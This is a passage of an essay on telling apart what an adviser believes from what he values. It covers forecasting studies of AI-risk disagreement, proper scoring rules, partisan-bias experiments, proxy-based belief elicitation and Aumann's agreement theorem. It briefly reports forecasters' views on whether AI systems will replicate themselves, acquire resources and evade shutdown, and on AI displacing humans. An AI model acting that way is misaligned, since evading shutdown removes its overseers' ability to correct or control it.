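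From start to end, the sceptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because policymakers had begun to respond to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had argued.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. One was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other properly. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the institute's online summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned group's case, they left out the first claim on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

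Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. The best crux they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers illustrate its effect with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

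| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are 22.7 percentage points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart if testers found the abilities and 19.2 if they did not. Blake gives a 15% chance that testers will find them, and Yael gives 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into a probability of 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale, learning the answer is expected to close 5.35% of the gap.

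Yael doesn't expect to become less worried, even though the expected gap narrows slightly. By her own probabilities, her average forecast after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9%, the same as her current forecast, as it must be for anyone who reasons consistently. The expected gap shrinks because Blake thinks testers are less likely to find the abilities than she does, and the combined probability gives some weight to his view.

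The most informative question was worth 5% of the maximum value of information for at least half the concerned participants, and 9.5% for at least half the sceptics. The staff lists are worth about as much to Ada and Ben, but would end their dispute because the two agree on what the nurses would mean. No question in the study came close to ending the dispute between the concerned participants and the sceptics, and Blake and Yael would disagree even more if testers found the dangerous abilities.

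Some questions had no value of information for a particular person. In *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's page accompanying the study's data and code, a sceptic called Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030.

The answers to other questions would push people further apart. Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast is 30%, would fall to 15% if three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030, and would rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't change her forecast either way. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so they should expect to disagree by about 10% more once they find out. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted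 would change their minds.

The sceptics' low starting forecasts also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise their estimate above 1%. The participants didn't give forecasts conditional on several surprising events at once, so combining questions might close more of the gap than any single question.

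Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional questions had two possible meanings. If a government passes strict AI regulations, the regulations may reduce the risk, but their passage may also be a sign that AI has become alarming. Most participants seem to have considered both what the event would cause and what it would be evidence of. Ada could run into the same ambiguity if she asks how well the plan would do "if the government sends more nurses", because Ben may reason that governments send nurses to clinics that are failing.

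### Agreement over a thousand years

The best-supported hypothesis was that the groups expected different things in the long run. Their forecasts were much closer together when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| Event | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
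|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes one of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The same, at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The medians come from separate questions and need not add up.)

The headline comparison, 0.12% against 20% and then 30% against 40%, changes both the outcome and the period. The second row of the table helps to separate the two effects. Widening the set of outcomes reduces the ratio between the groups from more than 150 to about 5, but increases the difference from 20 percentage points to 27. The difference falls to 10 points only over the longer period. So the groups agree more about whether AI could go badly wrong than their extinction forecasts suggest, but the concerned group expects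 it to happen this century and the sceptics mostly expect it later, if at all.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, AI systems would be worse at physical tasks than at cognitive ones, and society might choose not to deploy them widely. They also doubted that an AI system would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

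The remaining hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group gave more weight to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

All four hypotheses concern what the participants believed, or how they came to believe it. The researchers asked how likely each outcome was, but not how bad it would be or what participants would do if the other group's probabilities were correct. The forecasts might not have predicted those answers. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. Sceptics like these might support the same precautions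 as the concerned group despite a large difference in belief. Two people who both said 5% might also want opposite policies because one cares more about what AI could do for people alive today.

A researcher could ask two groups that disagree about a policy, such as a five-year halt to AI development, whether they would support it if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20%. If both groups switched at about the same probability, their disagreement would be factual. If they switched at very different probabilities, agreeing on the risk might not settle the disagreement.

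### Building a tree of questions

Good conditional questions can be hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to get better ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on those before it. The interviewers asked each person how likely it was that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a lot, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

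One question was whether by 2030 AI systems would curtail ordinary rights on a large scale in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of citizens from voting in a national election. Eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their view of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from two public forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular ones. Among those resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025, meaning that a difference at least this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

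It was fairly easy for the interview questions to do better than those from forecasting websites, because people on those sites choose questions about events they find interesting, and nobody had selected these for what they would reveal about extinction. Even the best interview question was worth only about 6% of the maximum. The ratings also record only how eight people say they would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues still want to check whether forecasters actually do so as the questions resolve.

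The method was expensive, and its inventors suggest shorter interviews with one or two questions each. That would suit Ada, who could ask a few people who have run similar health programmes what they would want to know before choosing, and then put their questions to Ben. Another advantage is that Ben wouldn't have picked the questions. But a tree built to predict whether the plan will succeed may contain no question about values, so Ada would have to add conditional choices herself.

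### Why a lasting disagreement does not reveal a motive

When intelligent people argue for eight weeks and hardly change their minds, an onlooker may suspect that one side wants something it isn't admitting. In its summary of one such debate, the Forecasting Research Institute considers a milder version of this suspicion. It asks how far beliefs about AI risk depend on explicit argument, on worldviews that are hard to put into words, or on influences unrelated to evidence.

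One reader of the summary argued that people who work on AI safety have more reason to resist changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose very little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The same reader suspected special pleading if the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments only when they were about AI. Another reader offered a more innocent explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with the past has few precedents to cite and so has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament.

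The forecasts fit all of these explanations. Researchers could test the charge of special pleading by checking whether the same people trust such arguments on other subjects, which the institute lists as an idea for future work. The importance of peers is also ambiguous. A sceptic who would follow other superforecasters may want to fit in, or may reason that if people they trust have changed their minds, there must be new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

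Even if Ada proved that Ben had a motive for his belief, that wouldn't show that his values differ from hers. A researcher might overestimate the danger of AI because it makes her work feel important, and still rank every outcome as the sceptics do. Ben could believe in the risky plan out of vanity because he designed it. If he shares Ada's values, he will still choose the safe plan when he assumes even odds. She would then know that his values are fine but that his estimate of 0.8 may be unreliable, which is enough to make ceding this choice to him a bad idea.

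Ben's continued disagreement after a long discussion should therefore, alone, raise Ada's probability that their values differ only slightly. Suppose that 80% of pairs with shared values and 90% of pairs with different values would still disagree after eight weeks. Her probability would rise only from 20% to 22%. Those rates are invented, and the institute's study can't provide real ones because nobody knows which of its pairs shared values.

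More evidence about the participants' beliefs will arrive in 2030, when most of the questions resolve. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an article on an earlier and larger tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes that questions resolving in 2030 will also show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views about long-term risks. A similar record for Ben would help Ada decide how far to trust his probabilities. She couldn't infer from it what he would do with them, since a man who cares nothing for distant people can forecast as accurately as anyone else.

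## Bets, rewards for accuracy and proxy questions

Ben has had nothing to lose by answering Ada's questions dishonestly. If he believes the risky plan has a 0.5 chance of success and says 0.8, he may win control of the foundation, and if the plan then fails he can say he was unlucky. Ada could pay him according to how accurate his forecasts are, so that misstating his probability would cost him money.

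### A rule that rewards honesty

Paying Ben in proportion to the probability he gave to the actual outcome would reward him for exaggerating. Suppose Ada offers him $100 multiplied by that probability. If he believes the plan has a 0.8 chance of success and says so, he gets $80 if it succeeds and $20 if it fails, which is $68 on average. If he says he is certain of success, he gets $100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, which is $80 on average.

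A *scoring rule* is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment from the stated probability and the outcome. Economists call the rule *proper* if stating your real belief gives you the highest expected payment. One of the most common is the quadratic rule. With a maximum payment of $100, a forecaster who states the probability *r* receives

$100\left(1-(1-r)^2\right)$ if the event happens, and $100\left(1-r^2\right)$ if it does not.

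If Ben believes the probability is *p*, his expected payment simplifies to

$100\left(1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2\right)$

Only the last term depends on what he says, and it costs him nothing when *r* = *p*. A Ben who believes 0.8 would expect these payments:

| What Ben says | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $75 |
| 0.8 | $84 |
| 0.9 | $83 |
| 1 | $80 |

The average penalty grows with the square of the gap between the probability Ben reports and the one he believes, so small lies cost him very little. Misreporting by 0.1 costs him $1 on average, and misreporting by 0.3 costs him $9.

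The calculation assumes that every dollar is worth the same to Ben. A forecaster who dislikes risk will give an answer closer to 0.5 than he believes, because that brings the two possible payments closer together. Economists can largely correct for this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in cash. Two other assumptions cause Ada more trouble. The calculation assumes that Ben gains nothing else from his answer, and that a dollar is worth as much to him if the plan fails as if it succeeds.

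### Paying partisans to be accurate

Political scientists have used payments to find out whether people believe what they say. American Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, and Republicans are more likely to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the two groups hold different beliefs or are just "cheerleading", which means praising their own side because they enjoy it.

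They start with a model of someone choosing between two answers, one of which flatters her party. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the flattering answer, *I* the payment for a correct answer, and *c* the pleasure she takes in cheerleading. The unit for *I* and *c* is the satisfaction of giving an answer she is sure is true. She gives the flattering answer when

$c > (1+I)(1-2p)$

If she thinks the partisan answer has a 30% chance of being right, she will give it unpaid only if *c* is above 0.4, and when *I* is 1 only if *c* is above 0.8. But if she has no idea which answer is right, *p* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0 whatever the payment, so even a slight taste for cheerleading will decide her answer. Because a gap between the parties can therefore remain under payment without reflecting sincere beliefs, Bullock and colleagues also tried paying people to admit that they didn't know.

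Their first experiment, part of a national internet survey in October 2008, covered 419 Democrats and Republicans, who had 20 seconds for each question. A randomly chosen group earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer, which the researchers estimate was worth about 17 cents. They scored answers from 0 for the most Republican to 1 for the most Democratic, and looked at the eight questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed. The average gap between the parties was 0.118 without payment and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55%. Answers to two further questions, about obscure historical facts, gave little sign that people were looking up the answers.

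The second experiment, in 2012, had 795 partisan participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They answered by moving a slider along a scale. One group received a flat fee, and another received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group had the same offer but could also earn a fifth to a third of that amount by choosing "don't know".

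| What the researchers paid for | Gap between the parties | The same gap as a change in unemployment under George W. Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 0.145 | 0.9 percentage points |
| Correct answers | 0.058 | 0.4 points |
| Correct answers and "don't know" | 0.028 | 0.2 points |

Paying people for correct answers shrank the apparent gap in beliefs by 60%, and paying them for both correct answers and "don't know" responses shrank it by 80%. In the published version of the paper, Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gap "may be more illusory than real".

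The 60% is stronger evidence for this than the 80%. In the third group, 48% of the answers were "don't know", and the researchers placed them all at the same point on the scale for both parties. That alone would cut a gap of 0.058 to about 0.030, even if the people who chose "don't know" had been as divided as everyone else. So the extra reduction shows hidden agreement only if those people really didn't know.

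The researchers have a reasonable argument that it was. The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so anyone who could rule out a fifth of the possible answers had a 25% chance of being right by guessing among the rest. That is worth more than a certain payment of 20%, yet 46% of answers were "don't know" when the payment was that low. Some people may still have had an opinion but preferred the certain money or wanted to avoid the effort of guessing.

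The unpaid answers were also more closely tied to how people planned to vote. In the 2008 experiment, unpaid participants whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic were 22 percentage points more likely to support Barack Obama. Among paid participants, the difference was only 13 points. The unpaid answers apparently reflected some loyalty. Likewise, if Ben says "it will probably work" without being paid for accuracy, Ada might learn more about what he wants than about what he expects.

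### Whether payment reveals beliefs or changes them

Later research mostly suggests that cheerleading is less important than it had seemed. The political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles, covering 242 survey questions, in which researchers had tried to reduce partisan answers. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, the share due to cheerleading is much smaller than the 2008 and 2012 experiments suggest. This share is an average over many questions and methods, so some topics may still attract a lot of cheerleading.

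PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose a news article about a political topic and then rated statements about it as true or false. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of them a reward for correct ratings, but still found a substantial difference between what Democrats and Republicans believed. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports a similar conclusion about the economy. Supporters of the two parties swapped their opinions of how it was doing after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and Graham attributed the swap to a real difference in judgement.

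Researchers also disagree about what it means when payment does change an answer. A participant may have no belief about the deficit under Clinton until a researcher asks. If she is a Republican, she might reason that Democrats spend too much, so the deficit probably rose. Political scientists call this *congenial inference*. If a payment makes her think more carefully, she may remember other things about the 1990s and answer differently. In that case the payment has changed her belief rather than revealed a more accurate one she was hiding.

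Suppose Ben says 0.8 when Ada asks casually and 0.65 when she pays for accuracy. If he believed 0.65 all along, he will presumably act on 0.65 once he has control. If he arrived at 0.65 only because the money made him think harder, he may return to 0.8 when nobody pays him. The second case is worse for Ada, even though Ben answered honestly both times.

She also has to judge one person, Ben, whereas the experiments compared the average answers of groups and don't show which participants were cheerleading. Nothing besides the payment depended on the participants' answers, and in 2008 Bullock and colleagues promised them that nobody would share their scores. Seventeen cents was enough to outweigh the pleasure of praising a party, but Ben has more at stake because his answers will decide who runs a foundation.

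### When the bettor cares about the outcome

Ada could offer Ben a bet. She sells him a ticket that pays $1 if the risky plan succeeds, and treats the highest price he will pay as his probability that it will succeed.

Suppose Ben believes 0.8 and wants to spend any money he has on helping people. If the plan fails, people far away will need relief, so a dollar will do twice as much good as it would if the plan succeeds. At a price of *x*, he gains 1 − *x* if it succeeds and loses *x* if it fails, and the loss counts double. The highest price he will pay satisfies

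$0.8(1-x) = 0.2 \times 2x$

which gives *x* = 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Ada would conclude that he is less confident than he says he is, and might suspect him of lying. The bet misleads her precisely because he cares about the people whom a failure would hurt.

In general, if a dollar is worth *k* times as much to him when the plan fails, he will pay

$x = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$

| Ben's real belief | Value of a dollar in failure, relative to success | Highest price he will pay |
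|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.80 |

In the last row, Ben might want money mainly to expand a successful plan. He thinks the odds are even, but he bets as if the plan had a 0.8 chance of succeeding.

The quadratic rule has the same defect. Ben would still weigh a dollar in one outcome against a dollar in the other, and his best answer in the relief example would again be 0.67. Tsakas shows the same effect for the wife of the paralysed man. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, so she does best under the quadratic rule by reporting a 90% chance of recovery, although she believes the chance is 10%. An experimenter who knew that a leading specialist also put it at 10% would probably accuse her of wishful thinking, even though she had responded sensibly to the payments.

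Tsakas also shows that no payment formula can fix this. Every formula offers a person a menu of payments. Because of the identification problem, Belief-only Ben and his twin rank all payments the same way, so they will pick the same item from any menu. One of them believes 0.8 and the other 0.5, so at least one must be misreporting.

He lists research on partisan beliefs among the work this problem could distort. That seems plausible for forecasts of who will win an election, since a dollar might be worth more or less to a Democrat under a Republican government. It is harder to see why the value of a dollar would depend on how unemployment changed years ago, so the objection is weak for most of the questions Bullock and colleagues used.

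### Bets that nobody can collect

If Ada chooses the safe plan, she has to cancel Ben's bet, because they never find out whether the risky plan would have worked. This can reward him for lying. Suppose she will try the risky plan only if he gives it at least a 0.6 chance of working, and he really believes 0.5. If he says 0.5, she takes the safe plan and pays him nothing. If he says 0.8, she tries the risky one, and he expects to receive $66 under the quadratic rule. A flat payment of $75 whenever she chooses the safe plan would remove this temptation, because $75 is what he would expect from an honest report if she tried the risky plan anyway. But she would have to know his belief to set the right amount.

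Bets about the far future are harder still. Someone who wins a bet that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 cannot collect. The usual remedy is to pay the person betting on extinction up front and have her repay a larger sum if humanity survives. If she gives extinction a 20% chance, she should, ignoring interest, be willing to take $80 today and repay $100 in 2100. But $80 invested at 3% a year would grow to more than $700 by then. The terms she accepts will depend mostly on interest and on whether she or her heirs expect to repay, so an observer can learn little about her beliefs from them.

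If Ben gets permanent control of the foundation, he may be the one who decides whether the plan succeeded, and Ada may have no way to make him pay if he loses the bet.

### The prize of control

Even a bet that they could settle fairly might be too small to keep Ben honest. Suppose Ben differs from Ada in values, believes the probability is 0.5, and needs to report 0.6 to get his way. This lie costs him, on average, 0.1² of the maximum payment, which is $1 if the maximum is $100. If running the foundation is worth $10,000 to him, he will lie. To stop him, Ada would have to raise the maximum above $1 million, and she would then expect to pay him about $750,000 for an honest answer. She could get most of this back by charging him a fee to take part, but he would have to be able to afford the fee and the possible losses.

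Tsakas describes two methods that economists developed in 1999 using very large payments, one by Edi Karni and the other by Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray. The methods' estimates get closer to a person's real belief as the payments grow without limit. Both methods assume a limit to how much the person cares about the outcome itself. Their inventors recognised that researchers can hardly use them except with hypothetical money, and Ben would have no reason to take hypothetical losses seriously.

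For small payments to work, Ada has to separate them from the decision about control. She could pay everyone at the foundation for accurate forecasts about all its plans, long before anyone asks for control. Ben would then earn money if he accurately forecast how many clinics will open by June, and his forecast wouldn't obviously gain him anything else. Ada would learn how honestly he forecasts when little is at stake, but she could not assume that he would be as honest about the risky plan.

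### Asking about a proxy

Tsakas deals with the first of these difficulties, the person's stake in the outcome, by asking about a *proxy*, a second uncertain event connected with the outcome. The person must have no stake in the proxy once the outcome is known.

Suppose the risky plan has had a small pilot study whose result is still sealed, and that Ada and Ben both accept that it has a 50% chance of having passed. Ada asks Ben two questions. If the plan succeeds, how likely is it that the pilot passed? If the plan fails, how likely is it that the pilot passed? Call his answers *a* and *b*, and let *q* be his belief that the plan will succeed. The overall chance of a pass must be the average of the two answers, weighted by how likely he thinks success and failure are:

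$0.5 = aq + b(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{0.5-b}{a-b}$

If Ben says 0.55 and 0.30, then *q* = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. If he says 0.70 and 0.30, then *q* = 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. The more likely he thinks success is, the closer his answer for success must be to the overall 50%.

Ada can pay Ben for both answers with the quadratic rule, using *a* if the plan succeeds and *b* if it fails. This avoids the distortion in the ticket price because Ben never has to compare a dollar if the plan succeeds with a dollar if it fails. If a dollar is worth twice as much to him when the plan fails, that doubles the value to him of every possible payment for *b*, whether the pilot passed or not, so his best answer stays the same.

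The method fails if Ben still cares about the pilot once he knows how the plan turned out. He might have designed the pilot and want the credit for it, or the pilot might have helped a village he is fond of. Tsakas gives the example of a mathematics student in a contest. The proxy could be whether her opponents had received extra training, but a student who is proud of her ability would prefer that they had, whether she won or lost.

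Savage's older method also relied on an assumption about stakes that no choice could test. Tsakas argues that his own assumption is easier to defend because the experimenter can first find out what the person cares about and then pick a suitable proxy. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* takes the more demanding position that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices.

### Where the 50% comes from

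In the pilot example, Ada and belief-only Ben can disagree about the plan yet both accept that the pilot has a 50% chance of having passed, if they also disagree about how well the pilot predicts success. If Ada gives the plan a 0.5 chance of working, she might put the pilot's chance of passing at 0.70 if the plan would work and 0.30 if it would fail. Ben gives the plan a 0.8 chance, and his figures for the pilot are 0.55 and 0.30. If records of many earlier pilots showed that 0.70 and 0.30 were right, Ben would have to give the pilot a 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 62% chance of having passed, and he could no longer accept 50%.

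In most of his examples, Tsakas avoids this by letting the experimenter set the probability. Suppose the paralysed man joins a trial in which he has an equal chance of getting a promising drug or a placebo. His wife says the chance that he got the placebo is 12.5% if he recovers and 75% if he does not. The equation gives him a 40% chance of recovery overall, which is higher than her belief before the trial because he may have had the drug. The chance that he both had the placebo and recovered is 40% × 12.5% = 5%. Since half of all patients get the placebo, his chance of recovery on the placebo is 5% / 50% = 10%, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial.

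Ada could do something similar without changing the plan. She could collect favourable reviews of it, half from experts and half from a computer that praises or condemns plans at random. She would then draw one, show it to Ben, and ask how likely it is to be the computer's if the plan succeeds and if it fails. The even split must be among the favourable reviews. If instead half of all her reviewers were experts, and experts praised 80% of plans that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail, the chance that a favourable review came from an expert would depend on Ben's belief. It would be 58% if he gave the plan an 80% chance of success but only 34% if he gave it a 10% chance, so Ada would have to know his belief before she could begin.

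### From beliefs back to values

Once Ada knows what Ben believes, she can use his choices to work out what he values. If he can't decide between the risky plan and a safe one worth 70, for instance, he could share her values and believe 0.8, or ignore the harm and believe 0.7. His answers about the pilot tell her which, because the harm *h* that he sees in failure satisfies

$100q - h(1-q) = 70$

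The twin would reveal a belief of 0.5, which gives *h* = −40, as though he welcomed failure. Ada would take such a strange answer as a warning that how much he values things depends on which state he is in, and she could then look for the reason.

This would be an excellent test if people could answer precisely enough, but I doubt that many people know their own conditional probabilities that well. With *b* at 0.30, an answer of 0.55 for *a* implies a belief of 0.8, and an answer of 0.59 implies one of about 0.7. That difference of four percentage points separates a Ben who shares Ada's values from one who doesn't care about the harm. An answer of 0.52 would imply a belief of 0.91, and 0.48 would imply one above 1, so Ada would know that Ben had made a mistake but not how large it was.

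The method also assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Tsakas suggests measuring how far a person departs from the theorem in a simple task, such as guessing which urn a coloured ball came from, and then correcting their answers. If the wife uses only the square root of each likelihood ratio, and so reacts too weakly to evidence, her real belief of 10% will look like 20% without the correction. The same habit would make Ben's 0.80 about the pilot look like 0.81.

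### How a calculating Ben would answer

If Ben wants to sound confident but hasn't seen the algebra, he will probably give himself away. He might praise the pilot and say that a successful plan would have had a 0.90 chance of passing it. If his other answer is 0.30, his implied belief in success is only 0.33. Most people would not guess that answering 0.55 instead of 0.90 makes them look more confident in the plan.

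But anyone can do the algebra in a few minutes. Suppose Ben believes 0.5 and his honest answers are 0.70 and 0.30. He wants Ada to think he believes 0.8, so he says 0.55 instead of 0.70. With a maximum payment of $100, this lie costs him money only if the plan succeeds, so its average cost is 0.5 × 100 × 0.15², or about $1.13. Claiming 0.8 directly would cost him $9. The proxy makes the lie cheaper because a small change in his answer produces a large change in the belief Ada infers.

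Ada can make lying harder for Ben by asking the questions before he knows their purpose, mixing them with questions about other plans, and using several proxies with different probabilities, so that he has to work out a new lie for each. If his answers to two proxies implied different probabilities for the same claim, such as 0.8 and 0.5, she would know something was wrong, though the cause could be honest confusion. With patience and a calculator, Ben could still make all his answers consistent. Using a proxy removes the distortion caused by his caring whether the plan succeeds, but he also cares whether Ada believes him. To counter that, she would still need to offer payments large enough to compete with control of the foundation.

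## How an ally responds to new evidence

Ada can learn about Ben without paying him by watching whether he looks for new evidence, whether he shares it and how much it changes his views. Much of this behavior will be on record from before he asked for control, when he had less reason to pretend.

She might first ask whether she and Ben come to agree. The forecasters who argued about AI risk for eight weeks hardly did. Some theorists think honest people who know each other's opinions should always end up agreeing, which would make lasting disagreement suspicious.

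### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann, who corresponded with Savage about the insurance example, proved the basic result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people must give an event the same probability if they meet these conditions:

- *Common prior.* They would give the same probabilities if neither had any private information.
- *Bayesian updating.* Both revise their probabilities by Bayes' theorem.
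- *Common knowledge of opinions.* Each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Allies don't have to share the information behind their opinions. Suppose a sealed report contains a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and the risky plan will work if the number is 1 or 4. Ada knows whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Ben knows only whether it is 4. Each knows which of these facts the other has learned, but not the answer the other got. The number is 1. Ada knows that it is 1 or 2, so she gives the plan a 50% chance of working. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 33%.

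Ada says "50%". Ben learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same if the number were in the upper half. Ben says "33%", so Ada learns that the number isn't 4. If she had known the number was in the upper half, she would now know it was 3 and say "0%". Instead she says "50%" again, so Ben can rule out 3, and he moves to 50% as well.

The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge once Ada and Ben have stated their final opinions, which in the example is that the number is 1 or 2. Ada might also privately know any of several more specific things. Her probability is common knowledge, so it must be the same whichever of them she knows. If she had only the common knowledge, her probability would be the average over these possibilities, which is that same number. The same reasoning applies to Ben. With a common prior, they would hold the same probability on the common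 knowledge alone, so their actual probabilities must be equal too.

If Ada and Ben have talked for weeks and are still at 0.5 and 0.8, at least one of the theorem's conditions fails. They may have started from different priors, one of them may update badly, or they may not know each other's real opinions because one of them is lying. Values don't appear in the theorem and matter only because a value difference could give Ben a reason to lie.

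### Whether disagreements are honest

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used results like Aumann's to argue that most disagreements are dishonest. The argument of *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) goes roughly as follows:

1. Honest truth-seekers with common priors would not knowingly disagree. Later versions of the theorem show this under weaker conditions than Aumann's.
2. People knowingly disagree all the time.
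3. The likeliest explanation is that random influences affect people's beliefs, and that each person starts out assuming that they reason better than others do.
4. When people criticise others, they reject this kind of self-favouring assumption.
5. So people who disagree are usually breaking standards that they apply to everyone else.

"Dishonest" here includes self-deception, so it would cover a well-meaning Ben who overrates his own judgement. The argument therefore gives Ada a reason to doubt his 0.8 but hardly any reason to doubt his values. It also applies to Ada, who has held on to 0.5 through the same conversations and may be overrating her own judgement.

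The third premise is open to challenge, because priors can differ without either person favouring themselves. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) describes a firm choosing between two technologies, where all the employees want the better one but disagree about which it is. A 2007 version of the paper also describes a general and her advisers who all want to win a war at the lowest cost but disagree about the enemy's strength, even after hearing each other's views. In both cases people may simply have started with different hunches.

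New evidence can even drive such people further apart. *Change my view PSA* describes this as rational polarisation between people who agree about how claims bear on one another but hold different background beliefs. Suppose an auditor condemns the risky plan. An honest auditor would condemn 80% of plans that will fail and 20% of plans that will work, while a jealous rival would do the reverse. Ada is 90% confident that the auditor is honest, and Ben is 10% confident. After they read the report, Ada's confidence that the plan will work falls from 50% to 26%, while Ben's rises from 80% to 92%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly. Ada should ask Ben why he distrusts the auditor before she concludes anything about his values.

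Ben might also become steadily more confident over time, which looks worse. People who reason consistently can't expect new information to raise or lower their own estimates on average, as Yael's forecasts about AI risk illustrated. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from this standard result.

This rule is about the average size of the movements, so most of them can still go the same way. Belief-only Ben thought there was a 7/8 chance that the staff lists would raise his estimate by 5 points and a 1/8 chance that they would lower it by 35. If ten unrelated plans each raised a question like that, and he was right about the odds, there would be a 26% chance that he raised his estimate all ten times. Ada therefore needs to know how far he would have lowered his estimate if the news had been bad.

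Kevin Dorst, first author on *Deference Done Better*, argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that the rule has exceptions when evidence leaves people unsure how they should respond to it. Suppose someone tosses a coin and shows you a string of letters with blanks. An English word fits if the coin landed heads, and none fits if it landed tails. When there is a word, you find it two-thirds of the time, and then you know the coin landed heads. When you find nothing, you can't tell whether you missed a word you should have seen.

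Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think a coin is 50% likely to have landed heads, and that looking for evidence has a 1/3 chance of proving it did. By Bayes' theorem, finding nothing should lower your probability of heads to 25%, which keeps the average at 50%. Dorst argues that it can be rational to lower it less because you are unsure what your evidence supports. If you lowered it only to 40%, your average would be 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40% = 60%. You could predict this increase before looking, but looking would still make you more accurate on average than staying at 50%. A critic could reply that 40% is just a mistake that happens to be better than not looking.

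Sincere people can examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Ben may search discouraging reports for flaws and read encouraging ones quickly. If he finds a flaw, he can easily recognise it, but if he finds none, he may wonder whether he missed one. He could then become increasingly confident in the plan without wanting anything that Ada doesn't want.

### Why an ally goes looking for evidence

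Since Ada learns so little from agreement, she might look at how hard Ben works to find things out. Che and Kartik study an adviser who investigates at his own expense for a decision-maker. They first assume that the two have the same preferences but different priors, and that both know this. As in the vaccination budget, the decision is a number and the loss is the square of its error.

Suppose Ada's best guess for the right budget is 15 million, and Ben, who shares her values, guesses 19 million. Each guess has a standard deviation of 3 million. A survey of the clinics would estimate the right amount with the same standard deviation. Because the survey would be as reliable as either guess, Ada and Ben would each move to the midpoint between their own guess and the survey's estimate. If the survey's estimate were 17 million, Ada would want to spend 16 million and Ben 18 million.

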